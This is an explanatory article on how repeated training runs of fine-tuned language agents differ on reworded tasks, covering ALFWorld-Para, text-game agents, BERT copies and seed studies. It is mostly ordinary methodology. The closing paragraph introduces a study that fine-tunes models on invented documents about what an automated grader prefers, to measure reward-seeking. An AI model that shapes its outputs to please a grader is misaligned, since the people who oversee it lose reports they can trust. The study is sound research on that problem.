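# Run-to-run variance in fine-tuned language agents and what one trained model shows about robustness to paraphrase

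## What is trained, what is reworded and what the score describes

A language agent is a language model that reads a description of a situation and a goal, then acts over several steps by choosing or writing text. Two agents from the same training procedure can get similar scores on the training wording but very different scores when the task is reworded. A robustness score measured on one trained agent may therefore apply only to that agent, not to the procedure that produced it.

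In a hypothetical example, a team runs the same training program twice and gets two household agents. Each solves 90% of its tasks when the instructions are phrased as they were in training. The team then rewords the instructions, changing "put a mug on the desk" to "set a cup on the writing table", and keeps the rest of the task the same. One agent now solves 80% and the other 45%. If the team had trained only one agent, it would have called its method robust or brittle depending on which of the two it got. *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (Zelinka, 2018) describes a real case in which trained copies of one model scored nearly the same on a game but diverged on its paraphrased version.

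The training recipe is everything fixed before training starts: the base model, the data or environment, the algorithm and its settings. A training run is one complete execution of that recipe, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) saved at one moment of a run. The original wording is the phrasing of instructions, observations or actions used in training. A paraphrased version poses the same task, with the same rules and correct outcomes, in different words. The paraphrase gap is a model's score on the original wording minus its score on the paraphrased version. It is 10 points for one of the invented agents and 45 for the other.

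### How a language agent acts

Researchers often study such agents in text games, programs that describe a scene in words, accept a typed command and print what happens next. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text simulation of household tasks built on TextWorld, an engine for these games. Its six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it (three separate types), examining an object under a lamp, and moving two objects of the same sort. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms familiar from training and 134 test tasks in new rooms.

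An episode starts with a goal, such as "Clean some spatula and put it in diningtable" (the simulator's wording), an example from *Multi²* (2026). The first observation lists the furniture in the room but not what is inside closed drawers and cabinets, so the agent has to search. At each step, a program assembles a prompt for the model. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), the prompt contains the task instruction, the recent history, the current observation and the commands that the simulator will currently accept. The model answers with an action, such as opening a drawer or taking the spatula from it. The simulator updates its record of the room and returns a new observation, or "Nothing happens" if the command failed. The episode ends when the spatula is clean and on the table, or when the agent runs out of steps, commonly after 50.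 The reward is sparse, meaning that the agent gets credit only for completing the whole instruction. The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent does this.

How the model arrives at an action matters for what follows. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, turned those probabilities into a choice among commands. For a prompt $p$ and a command $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of the command's tokens to get $P(a \mid p)$, corrected for length, and rescaled so that all the available commands sum to one:

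$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P(a \mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid p)^{1/|a'|}}$$

Other agents write the command freely, token by token. In both designs, rewording the goal changes $p$ and can shift the probability of every command, even though the correct command stays the same.

### What training changes and what rewording changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a base model, already trained on large amounts of general text, for a narrower job. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair a situation with the right response, and shifts the weights to make that response more probable. Shridhar and colleagues likewise trained their original ALFWorld agent to imitate the correct actions supplied by an expert program.

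Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent attempts tasks, and the training program records each attempt as a trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions together with the reward. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions from attempts that went better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. PPO, which Aissi and colleagues used, also restrains how much a single update changes the model. The agent then tries again with its new weights. In their experiments, this cycle continued for 500,000 steps.

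The goals in ALFWorld come from twelve sentence templates, two for each type of task. The standard test uses the same templates as training, so its score covers only the original wording. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) built a reworded counterpart, ALFWorld-Para, in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They rewrote each of 226 goal instructions in 29 ways, for a total of 6,554 paraphrases. For example, "put a book in sidetable" becomes "put a novel in the end table". The room, the accepted commands and the condition for success are unchanged. One agent with seven billion weights, which its makers had trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called GiGPO, fell 34 points, from 95.8% on the original wording to 61.8% on the paraphrases.

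Text other than the goal can also be reworded. Aissi and colleagues kept the content of the prompt but changed its presentation by reordering the sections, putting them between tags, or rewriting the whole prompt as running prose. Success rates fell by about 30% in the worst cases.

### Where chance enters a training run

The same training recipe can produce different models, because several steps of a training run depend on random numbers and at least one depends on hardware timing.

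Many recipes use LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains pairs of small added matrices. One matrix in each pair starts at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) changed the seed of their supervised runs, which varied both these starting values and the order of the training data. The seed also affected both in *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents trained by reinforcement learning.

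Data order matters because training proceeds in small batches, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Training on the same examples in a different order therefore produces a different sequence of weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) also lists other random steps in many training recipes, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, and random changes to the training examples.

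In reinforcement learning, the agent trains on trajectories it samples itself. It draws each action from the probabilities above and does not always take the most likely one, since otherwise it would rarely discover anything. One run may happen to find a successful way of searching a kitchen early, while another finds it much later or never. The discovery changes the weights, which changes what the agent tries next, and those attempts become the next training data. Two reinforcement learning runs therefore soon learn from different examples, while two supervised runs learn from the same ones.

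The environment can also be random. In *Machine of Death*, one of the games Zelinka used, the program randomly picks one of three fates for the player near the start, and each leads to a separate story. An agent that happens to see one story more often in training gets more practice at it.

The last source of variance is the hardware. Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. In ordinary single precision, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it computes in parallel, and the order in which it combines the results can vary between executions. The differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights led to vastly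 different final models. Engineers can remove this source of variance, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as a model whose training system is deterministic from end to end. However, determinism often slows computation. One set of rewritten routines for running models reduces matrix multiplication throughput by about 20%.

The training seed is the number that starts a run's random number generators. According to the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a run with a fixed seed will repeat exactly if everything else stays the same, which the hardware does not always allow. Even an exact repeat only reproduces one model and gives no information about the models that other seeds would have produced.

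### Chance at test time

A model's scores also vary after training, for different reasons. Its weights no longer change, but the program that runs it may sample its outputs, the environment may behave randomly, and the test contains a limited number of episodes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, standard deviations still exceeded 1.5 points in some configurations, because the software that runs the models has rounding effects like those in training. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and since an agent's earlier output becomes part of its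 later input, a small early difference could grow into a different solution.

An evaluation seed fixes the randomness that software controls in a test of a trained model. Changing it gives another measurement of the same model, whereas changing the training seed produces a different model. Papers use "seed" for both, so an average "over three seeds" may come from three trained models or from one model tested three times. Evaluation noise is the variation among repeated measurements of one model, and between-run variance is the variation among the true scores of models trained with the same recipe.

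### Two questions for one score

A robustness score can be used to judge whether a particular model is robust or whether a training recipe tends to produce robust models. A company about to deploy a checkpoint needs to know about that model. A researcher who recommends a training method needs to know about the recipe, as does anyone who will retrain, since the next run will produce a different model.

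The distinction is not new. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, separated a model, meaning one specific set of weights, from the learning approach that generates it, and pointed out that a significance test on a model's test results concerns that model only. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew the same line between an "artifact" and a "procedure". They summarised a procedure by its expected score over all the seeds it might have received. Call that average $\theta$. The score that a team measures on one trained model is then

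$$\text{measured score} = \theta + b + e$$

where $b$ is the amount by which this run's model happens to lie above or below the recipe's average, and $e$ is evaluation noise. More test episodes shrink $e$. They do nothing to $b$, because every episode uses the same weights.

Return to the invented agent that solves 80% of reworded tasks. With 100 independent episodes the standard error of its score is 4 points; with 10,000 it is 0.4. The team can now state the robustness of this agent very precisely, and it still has no evidence that the recipe also produces agents that solve 45%. On the question about the recipe its sample size was one at the start and is one now. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the general point that test items, runs and repeated responses each average over a different random quantity, so that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another.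 Kirouane and Petrocheilos met the difference in practice. The customary error margin for their 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, a figure that covers the choice of questions and leaves out any movement between training runs. When they retrained, that movement proved to be the larger of the two. (How to estimate $b$ and $e$ separately from several runs is a matter of statistics for later.)

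How useful the ALFWorld-Para results are depends on the question. Kim and colleagues averaged over three evaluation seeds, or 19,662 reworded episodes for each agent, but they tested only one set of weights for each combination of algorithm and model size, and took several of those sets from public releases. For anyone who plans to use the released GiGPO agent, 61.8% is a well-measured figure, although the episodes share 226 underlying tasks and so carry less information than the same number of independent episodes would.

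Kim and colleagues' comparison between algorithms is less well supported. Among the seven-billion-weight agents, the one trained with PPO led the one trained with GRPO, a related algorithm, by 10.2 points on the original wording and trailed it by 1.1 on the paraphrases. The ranking of these two checkpoints reversed, which Kim and colleagues read as a reversal in the ranking of the algorithms. With only one run of each recipe, nobody can tell whether a second pair would show the same reversal, and 1.1 points is a small gap given how much chance can affect a training run.

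Another of their findings is much better supported because it held across eight training runs. When a synonym replaced the name of an object, all eight agents trained by reinforcement learning, from four algorithms and two model sizes, succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. Each combination of algorithm and model size was still trained only once. Aissi and colleagues used smaller models, which take less compute to train, and trained with five seeds, which gives at least some evidence of how much a recipe's results vary between runs.

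## The text-game experiments that first showed the divergence

Two early experiments on the same text game gave opposite impressions of how trained agents cope with rewording. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Unbounded Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained an agent whose score hardly changed when they reworded the game's actions. Two years later Mikuláš Zelinka, a master's student in Prague, ran the same test on copies of his own agent, and the copies' scores diverged.

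The game was *Machine of Death*, in which the player walks up to a machine that tests their blood and prints a card with a vague prophecy of how they will die. According to a review from the year of its release, *[IF Comp 2013] "Machine of Death" by Hulk Handsome* (2013), the prophecies range from "OLD AGE" to "SHOT THROUGH THE HEART BY BON JOVI". The game has three stories, and the player can survive all of them by choosing well. The player picks from at most nine actions on the screen at a time and never types anything.

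To turn the game into a scored task, He and colleagues assigned each ending a reward by hand, based on whether the character survives, how his friendship turns out and whether he overcomes his fear. The best ending was worth 30, and every step before an ending carried a small penalty. Eight people who tried the game averaged −5.5 at first and 16.0 once they had experience.

### An agent that seemed robust

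He and colleagues called their agent the deep reinforcement relevance network, or DRRN. It consists of two small neural networks. In the version that did best, one network turns the description of the scene, $s$, into a list of 100 numbers, $h(s)$, and the other turns the text of an available action, $a$, into a second list, $g(a)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the value of the action:

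$$Q(s,a) = h(s) \cdot g(a)$$

Training adjusts both networks until this value approximates the reward the player can expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The networks receive each text as a bag of words, which counts the words and ignores their order. They started from small random weights, so the agent learned all its English from playing the game, whose actions use only 419 different words.

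The agent does not always take the action with the highest value. In this game it picked action $a_i$ with probability

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}$$

which makes a clear favourite almost certain and divides the choice among close rivals.

For the paraphrase test, two people reworded the actions but left the scene descriptions and the rules unchanged. Their 153 new action descriptions made 532 scene-action pairs, because the same action can come up in several scenes. The agent had never encountered 18.6% of the words in the new descriptions. Agents trained on the original actions then played the reworded game. Their average reward fell by only 0.7 points, from 11.2 on the original wording (standard deviation 0.6) to 10.5 on the paraphrased version (standard deviation 0.9).

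He and colleagues also compared the values directly, using one well-trained DRRN to value all 532 pairs in both wordings. The fit between the values for the original and reworded actions was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This figure is weaker support for robustness than it looks, partly because it describes a single trained model.

The second is that a good overall fit can hide changed decisions. The fit mostly reflects the large differences among values that span a wide range, but the agent's choice depends on the order of the few actions available. In one scene, people in the street look up in terror and run. A trained DRRN gave "Look up." a value of 16.6 and gave ignoring their alarm −21.5, so a rewording would have to change the values greatly to change the decision. In another scene, the player is drinking tea with a man. Asking about the blood stains had a value of 7.5,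 waiting 6.6, drinking the tea 5.5 and asking what the man was looking for 3.7. By the formula above, the agent asks about the blood stains 64% of the time and waits 25% of the time. If a rewording raised the value of waiting by one point, waiting would become the most likely choice, but the fit over 532 pairs would hardly change.

Stable values do not imply good play either, because an agent can misjudge an action in the same way however the action is worded. One baseline, a network that reads the scene and one action together and returns a single value, had a fit of 0.97, better than the DRRN's, but earned only 3.6. Another baseline, which reads the scene and all the available actions at once, had the lowest fit of the three, 0.84, but earned about 5.2 on the original game.

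He and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in August 2016 under a new title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. Other researchers could then use their reworded game as a test.

### Copies that came apart

Zelinka ran it for his master's thesis, *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, defended at Charles University in September 2017 and posted online the following January. His agent also values an action by comparing a list of numbers for the scene with a list for the action, but it builds the lists with an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Unlike a bag of words, an LSTM can distinguish a treasure chest on the left and a dragon on the right from the reverse. The agent is tiny, with 16 numbers for each word, 32 memory units and final lists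 of eight numbers. The scene and the actions pass through the same LSTM, whereas the DRRN has a separate network for each.

On the original wording this agent averaged 15.4, well above the DRRN. When Zelinka tested trained copies of the agent on the paraphrased actions, copies that had earned almost identical rewards on the original game "performed very differently". Some did as well as they had on the original, and so beat the DRRN, but others did significantly worse. Zelinka reported that he could not consistently reach the result of He and colleagues.

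His discussion of the game suggests why the scores could change so much. A playthrough contains few decisions that matter, and one wrong action can lead irreversibly to a part of the story where every ending is bad. Zelinka contrasts this with Atari video games, where an agent makes so many decisions that a single mistake matters little. When he tested his agent, it always took the action with the highest value, so it made the same choices every time it played a given story. Its score on *Machine of Death* was in effect the average of three outcomes, one for each prophecy. If a rewording changed one early choice and reduced the score for one prophecy from 28.5 to zero, the agent's average would fall by 9.5 points, assuming the three prophecies are equally likely. The agent would still make nearly all the same decisions.

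Luck can also produce a good score. Zelinka had a program play 10,000 games by choosing at random, and it finished with a positive reward in 8.12% of them, even though its average was −10.8. Such a program would rarely do well several times in a row, but a trained agent that always takes its highest-valued action will repeat a good path through a story in every replay, even if it found that path by chance. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that the agent understands the text, and rewording the text may reveal that one copy of the agent succeeded by luck without revealing the same about another.

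Zelinka concluded that a single test after training was the wrong way to measure generalisation. He proposed testing the agent on the paraphrased version at regular intervals while it trains on the original, and averaging the results. Whether this solves the problem depends on how one chooses the checkpoints. When he tested his agent this way, it handled the reworded actions in only one of the three stories, and only "somewhat successfully" there.

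### How much weight the observation can bear

Zelinka's observation in the thesis is relevant to the question of single trained models, but he devoted only a few sentences to it. He does not report the number of copies or their individual scores, so readers cannot calculate the variance between runs or tell whether bad copies were common. He also does not say whether the copies differed only in their training seed or also in how long they were trained.

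That last point matters because the agent had not converged on this game, so its score was still changing when training stopped. In two of the stories it had settled on the best possible rewards, 28.5 and 18.4. In the third its reward kept fluctuating. With equally likely prophecies, an overall average of 15.4 implies an average of about −0.7 in that third story, where perfect play would earn about 17. Some of the divergence on the paraphrased version may therefore come from when training stopped. Zelinka had a better candidate for the test, an agent trained on six games at once that reached 21.0 on *Machine of Death*, close to his estimate of 21.4 for perfect play. Testing several copies of that agent on the reworded actions would have shown whether the divergence persists after convergence, but he reports no such test.

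Evaluation noise may also have contributed to the divergence. In his regular tests on this game, Zelinka averaged the agent's score over five playthroughs, and the game picks a prophecy at random each time. For an agent that earns 28.5, 18.4 and −0.7 in the three stories, this random choice alone gives the five-game average a standard error of about 5.4 points. About one time in eight, five games will miss a given story. If Zelinka tested the copies this way, part of the difference between them on the reworded game came from the draw of prophecies, and their near-identical scores on the original wording would be just as uncertain.

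The small spread in He and colleagues' results seems to point the other way. The error bars on their learning curves come from five independent runs, and the standard deviations of their final rewards presumably do too. If so, five separately trained DRRNs performed about equally well on the reworded game, which shows that this game and its paraphrase need not make copies of every agent diverge. This evidence covers only one training recipe, and five runs cannot rule out an occasional bad run. A recipe that fails one time in five would still produce five good runs about a third of the time. The spread also depended on the size of the network. Two-layer DRRNs with 10, 20 or 50 units in each layer, instead of 100, had standard deviations above 2 even on the original wording.

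Zelinka's observation could still be right, because his agent differed from the DRRN in both its network and its rule for choosing actions. Zelinka shared part of the network between scenes and actions throughout. He et al. had also tried this and found that it sped up learning but made the learning curve less stable and the final reward slightly worse. As for the rule, raising the value of waiting by one point in the tea-drinking scene would take the DRRN from waiting 25% of the time to 48%, while an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would go from never waiting to always waiting. Small changes in the values could therefore have caused much larger swings in Zelinka's scores than in He et al.'s, even if rewording disturbed both networks equally.

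Even the claim that some of Zelinka's copies beat the DRRN needs some care, because the two papers scored play differently. Zelinka added up the rewards from every step, including the small penalties, while He and colleagues recorded average final rewards. Random play averaged −10.8 in Zelinka's tests, whereas He and colleagues' untrained networks, which choose almost at random, started at about −8. A lead of one or two points over the DRRN's published score would therefore mean little.

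*Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (Zelinka, 2018), a later and shorter paper on the same agent, reports that each experiment was run five times and that the agent has higher variance than the DRRN on *Machine of Death*. The final rewards are the same as in the thesis, which suggests that the thesis averages also rest on five runs. The paper's generalisation experiment used games the agent had never played, and on most of them the agent did about as badly as random play. The paper has no paraphrase test and still gives no scores for individual runs, so it does not show whether copies diverge under rewording.

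Both agents also differ from today's language agents in that they started from random weights, with one game as their only source of English. A reworded action may contain words that never came up in training. In a network like Zelinka's, the numbers representing those words stay at their random starting values, which differ from one copy to the next. A pretrained model already treats "cup" and "mug" as close in meaning, so fine-tuning starts with much less of that arbitrariness. Other sources of divergence may remain, and measuring them would take repeated runs of fine-tuned models.

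## How far repeated training runs differ, from BERT to the agents of 2026

In an early study of how much fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model can differ, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT as text classifiers. The copies scored almost the same on an ordinary test but very differently on an unusual one. Later experiments repeated the training of larger models, including some agents, and found differences between runs that ranged from very small to many points. The size of the difference depends heavily on the test, because runs may agree on material that resembles their training data and disagree on material that does not. Variation therefore needs to be reported separately for each kind of material.

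### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a pretrained language model that turns a text into lists of numbers. A small added network, the classifier, uses those numbers to choose a label. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and were trained for three passes over the same examples. They differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples.

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him", so the right label for that pair is entailment. The other labels are contradiction and neutral, and neutral means that the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. The training pairs came from a collection called MNLI. On 9,815 further pairs from MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

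McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that judge by shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" use the same words, but neither implies the other. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%. Randomness at test time contributed almost nothing to the spread, because a classifier of this kind gives the same pair the same label every time and all the copies faced the same pairs.

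HANS tests syntax rather than paraphrase, because a swapped pair keeps the same words but changes the meaning. The experiment shows that copies with nearly equal scores can differ greatly on unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show whether they also differ greatly on reworded input.

The copies diverged on only some of the unfamiliar material. The standard deviation was 5 points or less on more than twenty of the thirty kinds of sentence pair in HANS, usually because nearly every copy was right or nearly every copy was wrong. Close agreement between runs can therefore mean that a recipe fails reliably. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", yet no copy scored above 4% on passive sentences like this one.

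Although their MNLI scores were nearly identical, the copies disagreed about some individual pairs. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. For 28% of the pairs, at least one of the 100 copies was right and at least one was wrong. A few of the difficult pairs are close to paraphrases. Exactly 50 copies predicted that a man who bent down to "study the tiny little jeweled gears" had bent down to "examine the decorated gears". All 100 wrongly predicted that "Clearly, yes" does not imply "Obviously, the answer is yes". Single examples cannot establish how much the copies would differ on a paraphrased test, but they show that copies with nearly equal scores can disagree about a rewording and that all of them can get one wrong.

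McCoy and colleagues cite a similar result from Weber and colleagues (2018), who trained 50 copies of another kind of network to replace symbols. The copies consistently scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on the most variable of the unfamiliar tests they ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. That task was artificial, and the researchers had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training set. The BERT runs diverged similarly after training on ordinary sentences that nobody had chosen to mislead the model.

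### Five runs of an agent on unfamiliar prompts

Aissi and colleagues came closer to studying paraphrase, because they trained agents with five seeds per recipe and varied how the prompt was presented. They used two text environments. In TWC-Medium, the agent tidies a room by putting away one to three misplaced objects, and has to know, for instance, that a dirty plate does not belong on a bookshelf. In BabyAI-Text, it navigates a grid using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up".

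The prompt came in five formulations. P0 lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. P1 reorders these parts, P2 tags them and P3 puts them in running prose. P4, which Aissi and colleagues kept for testing, renames the sections ("Goal" becomes "What you need to do"), reorders them and adds an introduction.

This is a milder test than a full paraphrase. P1 and P2 mainly change the layout, and all five formulations use the same names for objects and commands, whereas ALFWorld-Para also replaces those names with synonyms. P4 is also partly familiar to some of the agents, because they were trained on P3, which has the same introduction about a messy house in which many things are out of place.

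The Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million weights solved at most 45% of the TWC-Medium tasks in formulation P0 before training, and over 90% after reinforcement learning on P0 alone. The largest drops, of over 30%, came from switching to P3 in TWC-Medium and to P2 in BabyAI-Text. Under P2, one trained agent with 780 million weights alternated between two actions four times before finishing the task.

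Larger models also scored lower on formulations other than P0. Llama, with seven billion weights, fell from 90% on P0 to 72% on P1, 75% on P2 and 79% on P3. A Flan-T5 with 2.7 billion weights fell from 93% to 89%, 84% and 74%. Llama's score dropped most when the prompt was reordered, while Flan-T5's dropped most when it was written as running prose. The paper gives no spread for these scores, so readers cannot tell whether another set of runs would rank the formulations the same way.

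### Making the agent's representations ignore the wording

To find out why the formulation mattered, Aissi and colleagues compared models' internal representations of the prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the smallest model before training, two different situations in the same formulation had an average similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two formulations had a similarity of only 0.38. The model's representation reflected the layout of the prompt much more than its content.

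Reinforcement learning hardly changed this. After training on P0, the two figures were still 0.99 and 0.38, and after training on all four formulations (P0 to P3), they were 0.99 and 0.37. Evidently, an agent could learn to act well in four formulations without representing them similarly.

Aissi and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss, a penalty that pushes the model to place matching inputs close together and different inputs further apart. Let $z_i$ be the representation of a situation in formulation $i$, let $z_j$ be the same situation in formulation $j$, and let $z_i'$ be a different situation in formulation $i$. The penalty is

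$$\max\left(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2+1,\ 0\right)$$

Suppose the squared distance between two wordings of one situation is 4, and the squared distance between two situations in one wording is 1. The penalty is then 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. It reaches zero only when the first squared distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. Training minimises the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus half the average penalty over pairs of wordings.

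An agent trained this way plays only with P0. The training program shows it the same situations in P1 to P3 only to calculate the penalty. In the smallest model, this method raised the similarity between formulations from 0.38 to 0.81 and lowered the similarity between situations to 0.91.

The test on P4 compared these agents with agents that had played in all four formulations. Neither group had met P4 in training. The success rates in TWC-Medium were as follows:

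| Model | Reinforcement learning on P0 to P3 | Reinforcement learning on P0 with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million weights | 77% ± 11 | 92% ± 2 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million weights | 80% ± 6 | 86% ± 5 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 66% ± 2 | 76% ± 3 |

The contrastive loss gave the higher average at every model size. The paper does not define its ± figures, but because the test used only one formulation, they are presumably standard deviations over the five seeds, with some evaluation noise included. If so, the contrastive loss made the smallest model's results much more consistent across seeds but had little effect on consistency for the other two.

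Scores vary enough between runs that a comparison with one run per recipe could have reversed the ranking. If the middle-sized model's scores follow a normal distribution, a single run of the multi-formulation recipe would beat a single run of the contrastive recipe about one time in five, although its average is 6 points lower.

### Did the runs agree on the familiar formulations?

The BERT copies differed much more on unfamiliar input than on familiar input. Checking for the same pattern in agents would require the spread of the five runs on each formulation used in training, but the tables in Aissi and colleagues give only an average over P0 to P3 with a single ± figure.

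For the agents trained on all four formulations, that average was 88% ± 4 for the smallest model and 87% ± 3 for the middle-sized one, compared with 77% ± 11 and 80% ± 6 on the unfamiliar P4. The spread was roughly two to three times as large on P4, as one would expect if the runs had learned the familiar prompts equally well but generalised differently. With the contrastive loss, the spread did not grow. The smallest model had ± 3 on the familiar formulations and ± 2 on P4, and the middle-sized one had ± 5 on both.

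This comparison is only suggestive, because the averages over P0 to P3 mix several kinds of variation. The smallest model had a spread of ± 13 even before any fine-tuning, when there were no training seeds to vary. Differences between formulations must account for at least part of such figures, and evaluation noise may add to them. Five runs also give an imprecise estimate of spread. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 11 points is compatible with a true value from about 7 to 32.

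In BabyAI-Text, the middle-sized model trained on P0 alone averaged 63% ± 24 over the four formulations. Most of that ± 24 may reflect good results on P0 and poor results on the other three, so it is not evidence that one training run came out 24 points better than another.

### Spread on ordinary tests

Runs can also disagree on tests that closely resemble their training data. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained two models with ten seeds on each of twelve language tasks and scored them on the usual benchmarks. They fine-tuned all of the about 350 million weights in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. They also trained the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, but only through small LoRA matrices.

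RoBERTa-large was stable on some tasks and erratic on others. The standard deviation of its scores across runs was 0.06 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and 16.8 points on COPA, a small set of questions about causes and effects. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives standard deviations.) The QQP result does not show that the model is robust to paraphrase, because the test questions come from the same source as the training questions.

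RTE appears in both of the benchmark collections that Bui and colleagues used. In this task, as in MNLI, the model judges whether one text implies another. RoBERTa-large averaged 85.0% in one collection, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 72.9% in the other, with a standard deviation of 16.7. The training settings presumably explain most of the difference. A standard deviation of 16.7 points is about what one would see if three or four of the ten runs had stayed near the 50% of random guessing and the rest had reached the mid-eighties. In that case, few runs would score near the average, and a single run would probably look either quite good or useless.

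Llama's scores varied less on ten of the twelve tasks, with standard deviations from 0.09 to 5.2 points. Bui and colleagues suggest that LoRA may be responsible, because it changes few weights. Their experiment cannot isolate LoRA's effect, because the two models also differ in size, design and pretraining.

Bui and colleagues also counted how often two runs gave the same answer to the same question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Llama runs averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, but two runs disagreed on 19% of the questions on average. They would have disagreed on about 40% if their errors had been independent, so the runs had much in common, but far less than you would expect from their scores. Even on QQP, where the RoBERTa scores were almost identical, two runs disagreed on 4.4% of the questions. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two models behave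 alike, even when the questions are worded identically.

A larger model showed the same problem in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 36 billion weights and uses about four billion of them for each token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA to teach it to reason in Greek. They trained it three times on the same 59,107 worked examples and changed only the seed. On 1,000 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic, the three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

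That range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change they had tried to the data or the training recipe. For example, training on the 15,607 best-structured examples instead of 15,607 random ones had gained only half a point. The one extra control run led them to drop five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one comparison between recipes, a difference of 6.9 points, because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

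Most of the weak run's shortfall came from logic, where it scored 35.6% while the other runs scored 56.2% and 54.0%. If the three subjects count equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which it trailed the other two. The weak run also omitted the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Format errors can also lower an agent's score substantially, because a simulator may reject a sensible action written in the wrong form.

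Other behaviour hardly varied. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. So how much training runs vary depends on what one measures as well as on the recipe.

The experiment shows that a large drop can happen, but three runs are too few to support Kirouane and Petrocheilos's interpretation that about one run in three goes badly. A recipe that failed only one time in twenty would still produce at least one failure in about 14% of three-run experiments. Their estimate of the standard deviation, 4.4 points, is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

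### Repeated runs that agreed more closely

Two other studies from 2026 found less variation. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained agents to do machine learning research by editing code, running experiments and submitting improved solutions. The agents were Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, and they learned by imitating successful attempts by GPT-5, a stronger model. The study used three training seeds for each size and tested every resulting model with three evaluation seeds.

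The test was MLGym, a set of 13 research tasks that barely overlap with the training tasks. Its combined score, called AUP, averaged 0.910 for the smaller trained model, with a standard deviation of 0.040, and 0.940 for the larger one, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The untrained models scored 0.871 and 0.904, so fine-tuning gained 0.039 and 0.036. The standard deviations are about as large as these gains, though they are only about 4% of the scores.

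Some of the spread is evaluation noise, since the untrained models, which have no training seeds, also varied by 0.012 and 0.025. If the standard deviations describe the three seeds, each gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. The runs agree well enough to rule out a collapse like the one in the Greek experiment among these models, but not well enough to measure a 4% improvement precisely. In the same paper's main results, only the evaluation seed varies.

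Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found closer agreement in a different kind of experiment. They fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about the coding style that an automated grader or some other authority prefers. They then gave the models short Python tasks and counted how often each model used a list comprehension, a compact expression for building a list, instead of a loop.

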